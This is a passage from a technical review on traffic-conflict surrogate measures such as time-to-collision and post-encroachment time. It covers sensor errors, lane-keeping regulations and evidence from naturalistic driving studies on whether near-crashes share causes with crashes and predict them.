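- PICUD, the gap that would remain if both cars braked to a stop, with the follower starting a second late;
- PFS, a score from 0 to 1 for how inadequate the gap would be if the leader braked as hard as possible;
- CFS, a similar score that assumes the leader keeps its speed;
- S-PDRF, the probability that the cars will overlap at a set moment in the future, given random variation in the other driver's acceleration.

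To make the comparison fair, Lu and colleagues adjusted each measure until it flagged all 28 high-risk events. They judged the results on four criteria. Accuracy depended on how many milder events a measure also flagged. Timeliness was the average time from the first flag to the end of the event, and efficiency was computing time. To test robustness, they added 2,310 sets of artificial errors to the relative speeds and recorded the change in F1, an accuracy score that combines missed events and false alarms.

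| Measure | Milder events flagged, of 57 | Time from first flag to end | Average change in F1 with speed errors | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 50 | 5.2 s | 0.019 | 0.2 ms |
| S-PDRF | 50 | 6.7 s | 0.004 | 3,226 ms |
| DRAC | 52 | 8.8 s | 0.016 | 0.6 ms |
| CFS | 53 | 10.9 s | 0.009 | 83 ms |
| PFS | 54 | 14.6 s | 0.006 | 297 ms |
| PICUD | 55 | 14.0 s | 0.008 | 25 ms |

No measure was best on every criterion. TTC was the quickest to compute and tied for the most accurate, but it gave the shortest warning and was the most sensitive to speed errors. S-PDRF was the least sensitive to errors but took about 14,000 times as long to compute as TTC. The measures that assume a braking lead vehicle gave the earliest warnings, but they gave them for nearly everyone.

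The accuracy results are poor in absolute terms. Only 36 percent of the best measures' flags were correct, compared with 33 percent if all 85 events had been flagged. This is partly because the test is severe. It measures how well the measures separate bad near misses from milder ones, not how well they separate near misses from ordinary driving. The requirement to catch every high-risk event also led to extreme thresholds. In one event, a real example of the tailgating problem, two cars were travelling fast at almost the same speed. To catch it, Lu and colleagues had to lower the DRAC threshold to 0.35 m/s², which is only 0.175 m/s² by the usual formula.

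Two of the criteria, early warning and robustness to speed errors, are also less informative than they look, because a measure that flags almost everything will do well on both. The risk labels were based on braking, so a nervous driver who braked hard for a minor hazard would count as high-risk, while one who braked weakly for a serious hazard might not.

The choice of measure matters even more when vehicles move sideways, where a developer can truthfully describe the same driving as extremely cautious or as mostly ordinary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part II* tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in front of it. There were no collisions. By minimum TTC, adjusted for the situation, the system was "ultra-conservative" in 98 of the runs. By a ratio based on the gap it kept, it was ultra-conservative in 20, normal in 36, and assertive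 or aggressive in 18.

In their 2026 review, Salah and colleagues conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. Ordinary TTC suits cars in the same lane. Crossing and turning vehicles need a two-dimensional version, which predicts where each vehicle's outline will be and finds the earliest overlap. Post-encroachment time (PET) also suits crossing paths. The review cites work by Li and colleagues in which one-dimensional TTC values differed from higher-dimensional ones by about 20 percent, even below 1.5 seconds. Near a 1.5-second cut-off, that is about 0.3 seconds.

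Even two-dimensional versions of time-to-collision (TTC) rest on assumptions about the vehicles' shape and direction. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated lorries with semitrailers cutting in front of cars. Ordinary TTC cannot identify sideswipes. An existing two-dimensional formula, which assumes that both vehicles point the same way, identified 7 of the 15 sideswipes. New formulas that treat the tractor and trailer separately identified 14. Matching the measure to the encounter helps, but an analyst who uses a different measure for each kind of conflict can no longer add the counts together as one quantity.

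### Near misses created and hidden by sensors

All these comparisons assume that the positions and speeds are right. If a sensor overstates the closing speed $\Delta v$ by $\varepsilon$, the recorded time to collision (TTC) for a gap $d$ is $d/(\Delta v + \varepsilon)$ instead of $d/\Delta v$. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, an error of 1 m/s changes TTC from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds. With a gap of 4 metres and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the same error changes it from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds, which is below the usual threshold. Two cars 1.2 metres apart in slow traffic, moving at identical speeds, would get a TTC of 1.2 seconds instead of infinity. Speed errors therefore create false near misses mainly in slow traffic. Analysts often score an encounter by its lowest TTC, so one bad reading can make a safe encounter count as a near miss.

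Forecasting adds further errors. Besides TTC, Bang and colleagues calculated predicted PET, which applies PET to the paths that a trained network predicts road users will take. In ten minutes at the Chattanooga junction, it flagged 783 pairs of vehicles in crossing or lane-changing conflicts, although the recording contained only 842 vehicle tracks. They attribute the high count partly to the network, which at first predicts that turning or slowing vehicles will continue straight ahead. At Intersection 3, the method also flagged 212 pairs of pedestrians and cyclists, many of whom were travelling side by side.

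Near-miss counts based on predicted PET are misleadingly stable when the cut-off changes. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 2.4 seconds increased the Chattanooga count only from 1,125 to 1,152, because so many readings, including false ones, were already at or near zero. The software assigns a value of zero whenever it predicts that neither road user will clear the shared area within its 2.4-second forecast, and wrong forecasts produce more values near zero.

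Other errors hide near misses. When a bus blocks the view, tracking software may lose a car and treat it as a new one when it reappears, which splits one encounter into two fragments that look harmless. Salah and colleagues note that such failures cluster where road users negotiate who goes first. Data are therefore missing mostly where near misses are most likely, and a tracker can score well on standard benchmarks and still fail there. Smoothing the tracks removes false peaks in speed and acceleration, but heavy smoothing can also flatten a real swerve or emergency stop.

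Agencies that buy near-miss counts from a vendor seldom check them by hand. Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif (2023), in *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool*, did so for the Kansas transport department. They ran 120 hours of video from two junctions in Overland Park through software from the company Transoft Solutions. They then took about a tenth of the conflicts it reported and timed them frame by frame. These are the average PET values for busy hours in sunny weather:

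| Software's category | Events checked | Software | Hand measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (under 2 s) | 51 | 1.78 s | 1.45 s |
| Minor (2 to 3 s) | 214 | 2.47 s | 2.13 s |
| Potential (3 to 5 s) | 373 | 4.03 s | 3.78 s |

The software's times were too long, which made encounters look safer than they were. According to the report, this happened because the software had difficulty locating vehicles' front and rear bumpers from different camera angles. For critical conflicts, the average error in PET ranged from 12 percent at one junction in sunny, quiet hours to 38 percent at the other in rain, though the 38 percent figure is based on six events.

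Errors in TTC were smaller. For critical conflicts in sunny, busy hours, the software's readings averaged 1.54 seconds and the hand measurements averaged 1.37. That 0.17-second bias still matters near a cut-off. Interpolating between the Chattanooga counts at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds suggests that, if the readings there had been 0.17 seconds too long, about 12 percent of the conflicts under 1.5 seconds would have been left out of the count. An agency could correct for a constant bias, but the errors in Kansas varied with site and weather, so they could also distort comparisons between junctions.

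The Kansas check cannot show how many near misses the software failed to detect, because the researchers sampled only events it had reported. To find the others, they would have had to watch the video without relying on the software.

### Thresholds in regulation

Regulators also use thresholds of this kind to decide how well an automated car must drive. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake without the driver's constant attention. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers it, requires these systems to manage risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. An annex describes two computer models of such a driver. If a model avoids a crash in simulation, the result serves as guidance that a human could have prevented the crash and that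 the automated system should too.

One model, the CCDM, uses fixed thresholds. It starts registering a cut-in when a vehicle in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It allows 0.4 seconds for risk recognition and 0.75 seconds for braking to start, and brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), predicts both vehicles' paths and brakes in proportion to PFS and CFS, two of the measures that Lu and colleagues compared.

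Olleja and colleagues tested both models on their 38 near-crashes. They replaced each human driver's reaction with each model's and left the other vehicle's path unchanged. With no reaction at all, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

- The CCDM braked in 34 events. In 27 of them it braked later than the human had, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds across the 34, and it crashed three times.
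- The FSM never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by more than 2 seconds in five of them, and once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

The CCDM's limit of 2 seconds on TTC probably did not cause its crashes. With braking that builds to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, the CCDM can avoid a steadily moving vehicle 2 seconds away at closing speeds up to about 26 m/s. The weakness is in the sideways threshold, which does not depend on the other vehicle's sideways speed. A car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane and drifts over at 0.4 m/s is just reaching the lane marking when the CCDM's delay of 1.15 seconds ends. If the car swerves over at 1.2 m/s, it is already 0.9 metres into the next lane by then. All three crashes involved relatively fast sideways movement.

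If the model reacts too late, it will classify some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, and a car could pass the standard while driving worse than the humans in these recordings. If it reacts too early, the standard may require cars to avoid crashes that no careful person could have prevented, and encourage them to brake whenever a neighbouring car wanders within its own lane. An earlier study by Mattas and colleagues tested the models on ordinary motorway driving and found that the FSM often braked for vehicles that never left their lanes, but ordinary driving could not show whether either model would cope with an emergency.

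The sample has its own biases. It excludes crashes by human drivers, which makes the model's three crashes look worse. This effect is probably small, since only three of the 685 cut-in events from which the sample came were crashes. Olleja and colleagues also left out drivers whom SHRP2 had recorded as distracted, which favours the humans. However, two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, so they were hardly the most careful drivers, and a model of a careful driver should have reacted sooner than they did.

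Another UN rule uses a threshold that deals with some of these problems directly. Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems that can change lanes. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* gives its critical distance to a car approaching from behind as

$$s = (u_R - u)\,t_R + \frac{(u_R - u)^2}{2a} + u\,t_G,$$

where $u_R$ is the approaching car's speed, $u$ the speed of the car changing lanes, $t_R$ a reaction time, $a$ the approaching car's braking and $t_G$ a time gap. The squared term makes the distance grow faster than the closing speed, which a fixed TTC does not. The last term remains when the speeds are equal, so the rule still requires a gap in the case where TTC is infinite. It works only if the sensors have detected the car behind.

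## Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

Even an accurate near-miss count describes events in which nobody was hurt. The usual reason for treating it as evidence about crashes is an argument with three premises:

1. Dangerous events form a pyramid, with many close calls at the bottom, fewer minor crashes above them and very few deaths at the top.
2. The same causes operate at every level.
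3. Chance decides how far up the pyramid an event goes.

The premise about chance is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. If dangerous episodes of kind $c$ arise $\lambda_c$ times per million miles, and a fraction $q_c$ of them end in a crash, then

$$\text{share of crashes due to } c = \frac{\lambda_c q_c}{\sum_j \lambda_j q_j}.$$

When $q_c$ is the same for every kind of episode, each cause has the same share of crashes as of near misses. Take 90 episodes in which the car ahead brakes suddenly and 10 in which a sleepy driver drifts off the road. If 5 percent of each kind end in a crash, drifting accounts for a tenth of the near misses and a tenth of the crashes. If instead 1 percent of the braking episodes and half of the drifts end in a crash, drifting accounts for about 5 percent of the near misses and 85 percent of the crashes. Both causes still appear among near misses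 and crashes, but a system that halved the number of braking episodes would cut near misses by about 47 percent and crashes by only 8 percent.

### From factory accidents to traffic conflicts

The pyramid comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American industrial safety engineer, whose version has 300 unsafe acts and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. In 1941 Heinrich wrote that the main causes of accidents without injury were, in average cases, "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". But Knipling and af Wåhlberg recount in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book conceded that severe and minor accidents might arise from different circumstances. Later critics pointed to factories that had reduced minor injuries far more than major ones. One of these critics, Hale, thought Heinrich might be right about some hazards and wrong about others, and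 advised engineers to "assume that the causes are different until proven otherwise".

In 1987 Christer Hydén, who developed the Swedish traffic conflicts technique, adapted Heinrich's pyramid to road traffic. Its base is ordinary traffic in which road users pass without disturbing one another. Above that come potential, slight and serious conflicts, and then crashes of increasing severity. Hydén's version needs a weaker assumption than Heinrich's, because a serious conflict is already close to a collision, whereas a worker can commit an unsafe act without coming close to an accident. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) lists Hydén's study among those that found a clear relationship between conflicts and crashes. But the counts can be related even if conflicts and crashes have different causes, because busy junctions have more of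 both.

### The 100-Car comparison

Guo and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute examined causes more closely, using data from the 100-Car study. That study followed commuters around Washington, D.C., for about a year and produced complete data on 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy, and a near-crash was any situation in which someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

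Under one proposed standard, near-crashes are a valid surrogate for crashes only if the two have the same or similar causal mechanisms and their frequencies are strongly associated across different settings. A workplace example shows why the causal condition matters. Suppose a machine injures hands and objects falling from the roof kill people. Hand injuries are more frequent, but a guard on the machine would not save anyone from a falling object.

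Counts cannot directly test whether near misses and crashes have the same causes, because a crash usually needs several factors to coincide and a count does not show which combination was enough. Guo and colleagues therefore checked whether the same factors were present in both kinds of event. Of six factors, including distraction, weather and blocked views, an average of 2.04 were present in crashes and 2.14 in near-crashes. Crashes had clearly more factors only in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, with an average of 2.93 against 2.27.

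They also compared the events with about 17,000 random six-second samples of ordinary driving. Each odds ratio below is the odds that a factor was present in an event divided by the odds that it was present in ordinary driving, so 1 means no added risk. The column for near-crashes alone comes from subtracting the crashes from the combined counts.

| Factor | Crashes alone | Near-crashes alone | Both combined |
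|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Bad weather | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Darkness, dawn or dusk | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Each factor is associated with crashes and near-crashes in the same direction, but the association with near-crashes is weaker. Guo and colleagues concluded that adding near-crashes makes the risk estimate more precise but biases it low, so it can serve as a lower bound on the true risk. They found no evidence that the causal mechanisms differ. They endorsed near-crashes as a surrogate for assessing risk factors in studies with few crashes, but did not claim that they suit every purpose.

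They acknowledge that with only 69 crashes, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. For drowsiness, the 95 percent confidence interval from crashes alone runs from 3.9 to 12.9. Their appendix also contains differences that the six-factor comparison misses. They recorded the action that set off each event, called the precipitating factor. Eight of the 69 crashes had a precipitating factor that did not occur in any of the 761 near-crashes. In four of the eight, another vehicle hit a volunteer's car that had been stopped for more than two seconds.

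### Manoeuvres and consequences

Ronald Knipling, an American truck-safety consultant, rejects the comparison in *Naturalistic Driving Events* because researchers define crashes by their consequences (damage, injury or death) but near misses by drivers' manoeuvres. A near miss enters the data when a driver brakes or swerves beyond a limit that researchers chose, so the researchers also determine how many events of each type the data contain. In one truck study, a team that wanted more evidence on fatigue added 1,118 lane deviations to 1,075 other events, a proportion that was not based on real crashes. Knipling sees no reason why such a mixture should have the same causes as serious crashes, which do most of the harm.

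Knipling then used Guo and colleagues' tables to compare how crashes and near-crashes were distributed across the categories of a variable. For weather, the two distributions correlated at +0.99. For precipitating factors, which are much closer to causes, the correlation was +0.18.

The weather correlation is almost no evidence that crashes and near-crashes share causes. Clear weather accounted for 78 percent of crashes and 79 percent of near-crashes, and the correlation is bound to be high when one category is that large. Ordinary driving would also correlate highly with crashes, since 92 percent of the random samples came from clear or cloudy weather, as did 92 percent of near-crashes and 87 percent of crashes.

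The correlation for precipitating factors is only +0.18 because some factors made up very different shares of crashes and near-crashes. A vehicle ahead slowing down set off 175 near-crashes and no crashes. Running over the right edge of the road set off 14 crashes, a fifth of the total, but only 21 near-crashes, or 3 percent. The exact correlation depends heavily on the slowing vehicles. Leaving them out raises it to +0.41, which is still far from a match.

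Knipling next notes that single-vehicle events, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54 percent of crashes but 8 percent of near-crashes. Most of these crashes were minor, which weakens the contrast. Of the 37 single-vehicle crashes, 25 were in the mildest grade, which consisted of tyre strikes and other low-force contacts, and only two of the 12 crashes reported to the police involved a single vehicle. Knipling and af Wåhlberg report a similar pattern in the larger SHRP2 study, where road departures made up 64 percent of the 597 minor contacts but 12 percent of the 98 most severe crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 54 percent of the most severe crashes, so near-crashes dominated by rear-end conflicts resemble SHRP2's severe crashes more than its minor ones. This does not show that they resemble fatal crashes, because in national data the single-vehicle share rises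 sharply with severity.

### Drivers who did not react

In the 100-Car study, the volunteer drivers reacted before 66 percent of the crashes and 95 percent of the near-crashes. Much of this gap follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action. In most of the near-crashes where the volunteer did nothing, the conflict was with a vehicle behind, whose driver could brake instead. The gap is widest in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where volunteers reacted in all 377 near-crashes with a recorded response but in only 5 of 14 crashes.

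Guo and colleagues treat whatever created the danger as the cause, and the driver's last response as affecting only the outcome. They therefore don't take differences in that response as evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes. The same distracted glance could lead to a near-crash if the driver looks up in time and to a crash if not.

Knipling replies that a failure to react is often the cause of a crash. In a standard classification of driver error, three of the four main categories involve an absent or faulty response: the driver is asleep, does not recognise the hazard, or handles the vehicle badly while trying to avoid it. These categories accounted for 65 percent of the known driver errors in the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, a national investigation of serious truck crashes, and 63 percent in a similar study of crashes in general.

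Knipling's argument is stronger when near misses are used to evaluate a safety system. Guo and colleagues' definition, which leaves the reaction out of the causes, works for studying whether wet roads are dangerous. But automatic braking is meant to supply the missing reaction, so the definition would exclude what the system is designed to change.

The problem is clearest with tired truck drivers. The table compares serious crashes from the national study with 915 events that instruments recorded in trucks, nearly all without contact.

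| Characteristic | Recorded truck events | Crashes with injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Truck driver asleep as the immediate cause | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Vehicle failure as the immediate cause, of those assigned to the truck | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Some of these differences may come from the method of observation. Bocanegra, Hickman and Hanowski (2016), in *Comparative Analysis of the Large Truck Crash Causation Study and Naturalistic Driving*, point out that cameras in a cab show how the driver responds but not mechanical faults. This could explain the zero for vehicle failure, but it less easily explains the shortage of sleeping drivers, since a camera pointed at the face should show them.

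Knipling also cites a truck study by Hanowski and colleagues in which near misses and similar events were least frequent in the hours before dawn, when crashes caused by fatigue peak. In another study, of 3,270 events, the risk of an event was 1.9 times higher when drivers seemed less tired. A regulator who set truckers' working hours by near-miss rates could conclude that driving before dawn was safest.

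Two explanations fit these results. A driver who has fallen asleep does not brake or swerve, so the event enters the data only if it ends in contact or a lane deviation. Roads are also emptier before dawn, so conflicts with other vehicles are less likely. Traffic seemed to matter in the 100-Car data, where 59 percent of crashes but only 32 percent of near-crashes happened in free-flowing traffic.

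The truck results also undermine the idea that near-crashes give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound should still show the correct direction of the effect, as it did for drowsiness in the 100-Car data, but for these truck drivers the near misses made drowsiness look protective. Guo and colleagues found the lower-bound pattern for five factors in one set of drivers, and it is not mathematically guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

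Near misses may still identify risky people. Drivers with more near-crashes tended to have more crashes, but Knipling notes that a single habit such as speeding could produce that link even if near-crashes and crashes don't have the same causes overall.

### Narrower crash types

Knipling accepts that a specific near miss may stand in for a specific kind of crash, and gives hard braking and forward collisions in traffic as an example. Knipling and af Wåhlberg provide some support for matching near misses to crashes by type. They sorted the causes of at-fault crashes in the two national investigations into nine categories. The type of crash was a better guide to its causes than the type of vehicle. Within each investigation, the cause profiles of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes were negatively correlated, at −0.35 in one and −0.15 in the other. Between investigations, the profiles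 correlated at +0.67 for single-vehicle crashes and +0.75 for multi-vehicle crashes, although one investigation covered large trucks and the other did not focus on them.

Guo and colleagues' appendix allows the same test for near-crashes. Among single-vehicle events, the precipitating factors of crashes and near-crashes correlate at +0.93. Among conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the type Knipling suggested, the correlation is only +0.35.

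The reason is that "conflict with a vehicle ahead" combines two different situations. In 160 near-crashes the vehicle ahead was slowing down, but no crash began that way. In 14 of the 15 crashes it had stopped, as it had in 127 near-crashes. If all 395 conflicts had been equally likely to end in a crash, about six crashes would be expected to involve a slowing vehicle, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 2,900. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the category was chosen after seeing the data, but there is also a physical reason to expect the difference, since a driver who looks up late has more room if the vehicle ahead is still moving.

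Road surface also mattered. On dry roads, 8 of 342 conflicts with a vehicle ahead (2 percent) ended in a crash, compared with 7 of 53 (13 percent) on wet, icy or snowy roads. So even within one crash type, the premise that chance alone decides the outcome fails. An analyst could split the data again, by surface and by whether the vehicle ahead had stopped, but each split leaves fewer crashes for checking the near-miss measure.

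Lane departures offer another test because they are well defined and correspond to an obvious type of crash, in which a vehicle leaves the road. *Fleetwide Models of Lane Departure Warning and Prevention Systems* (Johnson, 2016) attributes nearly a third of American traffic deaths to vehicles leaving the road. Drivers also often drift over lane markings without harm. Johnson measured these drifts in two studies of everyday driving and compared them with reconstructions of real road-departure crashes. The everyday departures were much less severe.

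Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, found the same kind of difference in a much larger dataset. They searched 36 million miles of driving by more than 3,800 people and identified about 300,000 lane and road departures besides the crashes and near-crashes. These departures happened at higher speeds and smaller angles than the crashes and near-crashes, and most crossed the line at an angle of 2 degrees or less.

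The angle at which a car leaves its lane affects how long the driver has to recover. A car travelling at 30 m/s that leaves its lane at 1 degree moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so the driver has almost four seconds to correct the drift before the car crosses a 2-metre shoulder. At 20 m/s and 10 degrees, the car crosses the same shoulder in 0.6 seconds, which leaves almost no time to correct it.

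Drifts and crashes may also begin differently. In Ali and colleagues' data, loss of control preceded 22 percent of the crashes in which a vehicle unintentionally left the road and 69 percent of those in which it unintentionally left its lane. A count of gentle drifts says little about skids. It might still be useful for the remaining crashes, which include most of the road departures, if some of the drifts would have continued without a correction. But the shared label "lane departure" does not establish that, and the difference in angle suggests that most drifts are part of normal steering. Ali and colleagues put crashes and near-crashes in one group, so their comparison supports a boundary between ordinary drifts and emergencies but does not show how closely near-crashes resemble crashes.

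### Near-crashes graded by severity

If mild near-crashes are the ones that match crashes poorly, sorting near-crashes by severity should help. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity in Naturalistic Driving* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024), from Virginia Tech, describes a procedure for rating near-crashes on a four-grade scale from "lower" to "critical". Raters watch the video and consider the relative speed, the time to collision and the type of conflict. They can raise the grade if the other party is especially vulnerable, such as a pedestrian. With minimal guidance, raters sometimes gave the same event grades that differed by two levels or more. Training and reference sheets improved agreement.

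This partly answers Knipling's complaint about definitions. McClafferty and Walker note that drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so the force of the manoeuvre can exaggerate the danger. They also base their grades on how soon a collision would have happened and how bad it could have been, which ties the definition of a near miss more closely to its possible consequences.

The second step came in July 2026 with *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*. Raters graded 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2 by hand. The researchers then compared the grades with SHRP2's crashes, which already had four severity levels, and with samples of ordinary driving, to see whether each grade of near-crash looked more like an emergency or a normal trip. They also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to see which variables were most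 predictive and whether they had similar effects in crashes and near-crashes.

The study calls near-crashes a practical and validated alternative for studying crash risk, but only for events of high and moderate severity. This restriction makes sense because a mild near-crash may need little more than the correction that drivers make on any trip, and the study leaves extreme crashes to future research.

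Leaving out extreme crashes is a serious omission if the target outcome is death. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3 percent of crashes without injury, 8 percent of those with injuries and 15 percent of fatal ones. They also cite an Australian study in which extreme or illegal behaviour was a factor in 66 percent of fatal car crashes and 18 percent of others. Near-crashes of ordinary commuters are unlikely to involve much drowsiness or extreme or illegal behaviour.

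SHRP2 can do little to fill the gap, because most of its crashes were minor too. Knipling and af Wåhlberg report that only 7 percent had significant potential for injury, and another 10 percent were serious enough to report to the police. A near-crash that resembles the average SHRP2 crash may therefore resemble only a minor one, such as scraping a kerb. The 2026 study reduces this problem by comparing severity levels separately, but it still measures only how similar the events are. A new braking system can affect two events differently even when their speeds, weather and distractions are similar.

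### Which premises survive

The pyramid still describes how often events happen, although researchers set the width of its lower levels when they choose their thresholds. Near misses and crashes share many causes, but in different proportions. The proportions are most similar when the near misses are severe and match one type of crash. For drivers who never react, the proportions among near misses can be badly wrong.

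The odds of a crash depended on whether the driver responded, whether the vehicle ahead had stopped and whether the road was dry, so chance alone does not decide whether an event ends in a near miss or a crash. A near-miss count can still be informative, but someone has to measure the fraction $q_c$ for each kind of event, and measure it again when a new system changes how vehicles respond.

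## Whether near-miss counts predict crash counts

Road agencies would like to turn a near-miss count into a crash forecast by multiplying it by a known ratio. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, set out how to judge such a forecast. Its target is the expected number of crashes, which is the long-run average for a place if conditions stay the same. Last year's crash total is only a noisy reading of that average. The forecast is

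$$\hat{\lambda} = \hat{\pi}\,\hat{c},$$

where $\hat{c}$ estimates the expected number of near misses and $\hat{\pi}$ is the crash-to-near-miss ratio, usually taken from other places. A technique is valid if its forecasts are unbiased, meaning right on average, and if their variance is small enough for the purpose. This makes validity a matter of degree, and it lets an analyst compare techniques by their variance.

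Both factors contribute to the error. If their errors are independent, and $v$ stands for the standard error as a share of the true value, then

$$v_\lambda^2 = v_\pi^2 + v_c^2 + v_\pi^2 v_c^2.$$

When near misses occur independently at a constant rate, a count of $n$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the error in the crash forecast for three near-miss counts.

| Near misses counted | Ratio known exactly | Ratio uncertain by 20% | Ratio uncertain by 50% |
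|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 29% | 55% |
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 50% |

Counting more near misses soon stops improving the estimate of the crash rate, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the ratio of crashes to near misses. If that ratio is uncertain by 50 percent, even an unlimited number of near misses gives an estimate only about as precise as a record of four crashes, which also has a relative error of about 50 percent. If the ratio is uncertain by 20 percent, the estimate is as precise as a record of 25 crashes. At a junction with one crash a year, using near misses would save an agency four years of waiting in the first case and 25 in the second.

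### How much the ratio varies

The 100-Car study had about 9 crashes per 100 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found that this ratio changed with traffic density. The last column below applies the overall ratio to each row.

| Traffic | Near-crashes | Crashes | Crashes per 100 near-crashes | Crashes forecast from the overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 244 | 41 | 17 | 22 |
| Some restrictions | 233 | 14 | 6 | 21 |
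| Stable but restricted | 191 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Unstable, with slowdowns | 64 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Stop-and-go or forced flow | 29 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The forecast is about half the true figure in free-flowing traffic and two and a half times the true figure in stable, restricted traffic. An agency using it would spend too little on quiet roads. Guo and colleagues suggest that cars on quiet roads have few chances to get in each other's way, and that drivers may be more alert in denser traffic.

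As with weather, one dominant category can produce a high correlation that hides variation in the ratio of crashes to near-crashes. Across four types of road surface, crash and near-crash counts had an $R^2$ of 0.99, with dry roads supplying 654 of the 760 near-crashes. Yet the ratio ranged from 8 crashes per 100 near-crashes on dry roads to one crash per near-crash on snow, where there were four of each.

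Adding near-crashes to crash data can also hide a real risk factor if the ratio of near-crashes to crashes differs with and without that factor. In an invented example by Guo and colleagues, drivers are distracted in 10 of 15 crashes and in 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving, which gives an odds ratio of 4. Adding 45 near-crashes, 30 of which involve distraction, leaves the odds ratio at 4 and narrows its confidence interval from 1.35–11.79 to 2.13–7.52. But if only 15 of the 45 involve distraction, the odds ratio falls to 1.43 and is no longer statistically significant.

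An analyst cannot use a ratio of near misses to crashes from a study that defines near misses differently. Guo and colleagues cite simulation research that produced about 20,000 conflicts for every real crash, compared with 11 near-crashes per crash in their own data.

### Places, drivers and software versions

Near misses and crashes can go together across places, across drivers or across versions of a system. Success in one of these comparisons does not carry over to the others, because different things vary in each. Junctions differ in layout and traffic, drivers differ in habits and mileage, and software versions differ in how they respond to danger. Here is an invented example with two junctions and one software update:

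| Junction | Near misses, old version | Crashes, old version | Near misses, new version | Crashes, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Busy | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 10 |

Within each version, the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same at both junctions, so near-miss counts would rank the junctions correctly by crash count. But the update halved near misses without preventing any crashes. A developer who had validated the measure by comparing junctions would have had no warning that this could happen.

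The evidence on drivers comes from the 100-Car study. Knipling reports a correlation of +0.21 between drivers' crashes and near-crashes, but the figure is actually a coefficient from a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts. Guo and colleagues fitted

$$\ln(\text{expected crashes}) = -2.31 + 0.21 \times \text{near-crashes}$$

to 234 drivers. Each additional near-crash multiplies a driver's expected crashes by $e^{0.21}$, or 1.23. A driver with no near-crashes would expect 0.10 crashes during the study, and a driver with ten would expect 0.81.

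The model doesn't account for mileage, which probably exaggerates the link between near-crashes and crashes. Only 109 people were primary drivers of the instrumented cars. Most of the others were relatives and friends who drove them occasionally, and someone who borrowed a car twice had little chance to have either. An insurer might still use near-crashes to identify customers likely to crash, since it may not matter to the insurer whether the cause is mileage, speeding or poor judgement, but a developer comparing two braking systems needs to know the cause.

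### Google's hard-braking study

The largest recent test across locations is *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), by Google and its academic partners. It compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's software for connecting a phone to a car's display. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines hard braking as a deceleration of more than 3 m/s². Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did.

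Li and colleagues used a negative binomial model, which resembles Poisson regression but allows crash counts to vary more than chance alone would produce. With $V$ for traffic volume, $L$ for segment length, $m$ for years of crash records and $h$ for hard-braking events per mile driven, the model is

$$\text{expected crashes} = V L m \times \exp(\beta_0 + \beta \ln h + \text{other road features}).$$

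The other features in the published results are road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, the presence of a ramp and how much the road turns. The abstract also lists slope and speed among the controls, but neither appears in the results.

The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.23 in Virginia (standard error 0.02) and 0.02 in California (standard error 0.007), and both are statistically significant. Doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with $2^\beta$ times as many expected crashes, which is 17 percent more in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. These percentages assume a natural logarithm. The paper does not give the base of its log predictor, and with base 10 the increases would be only 7 and 0.6 percent.

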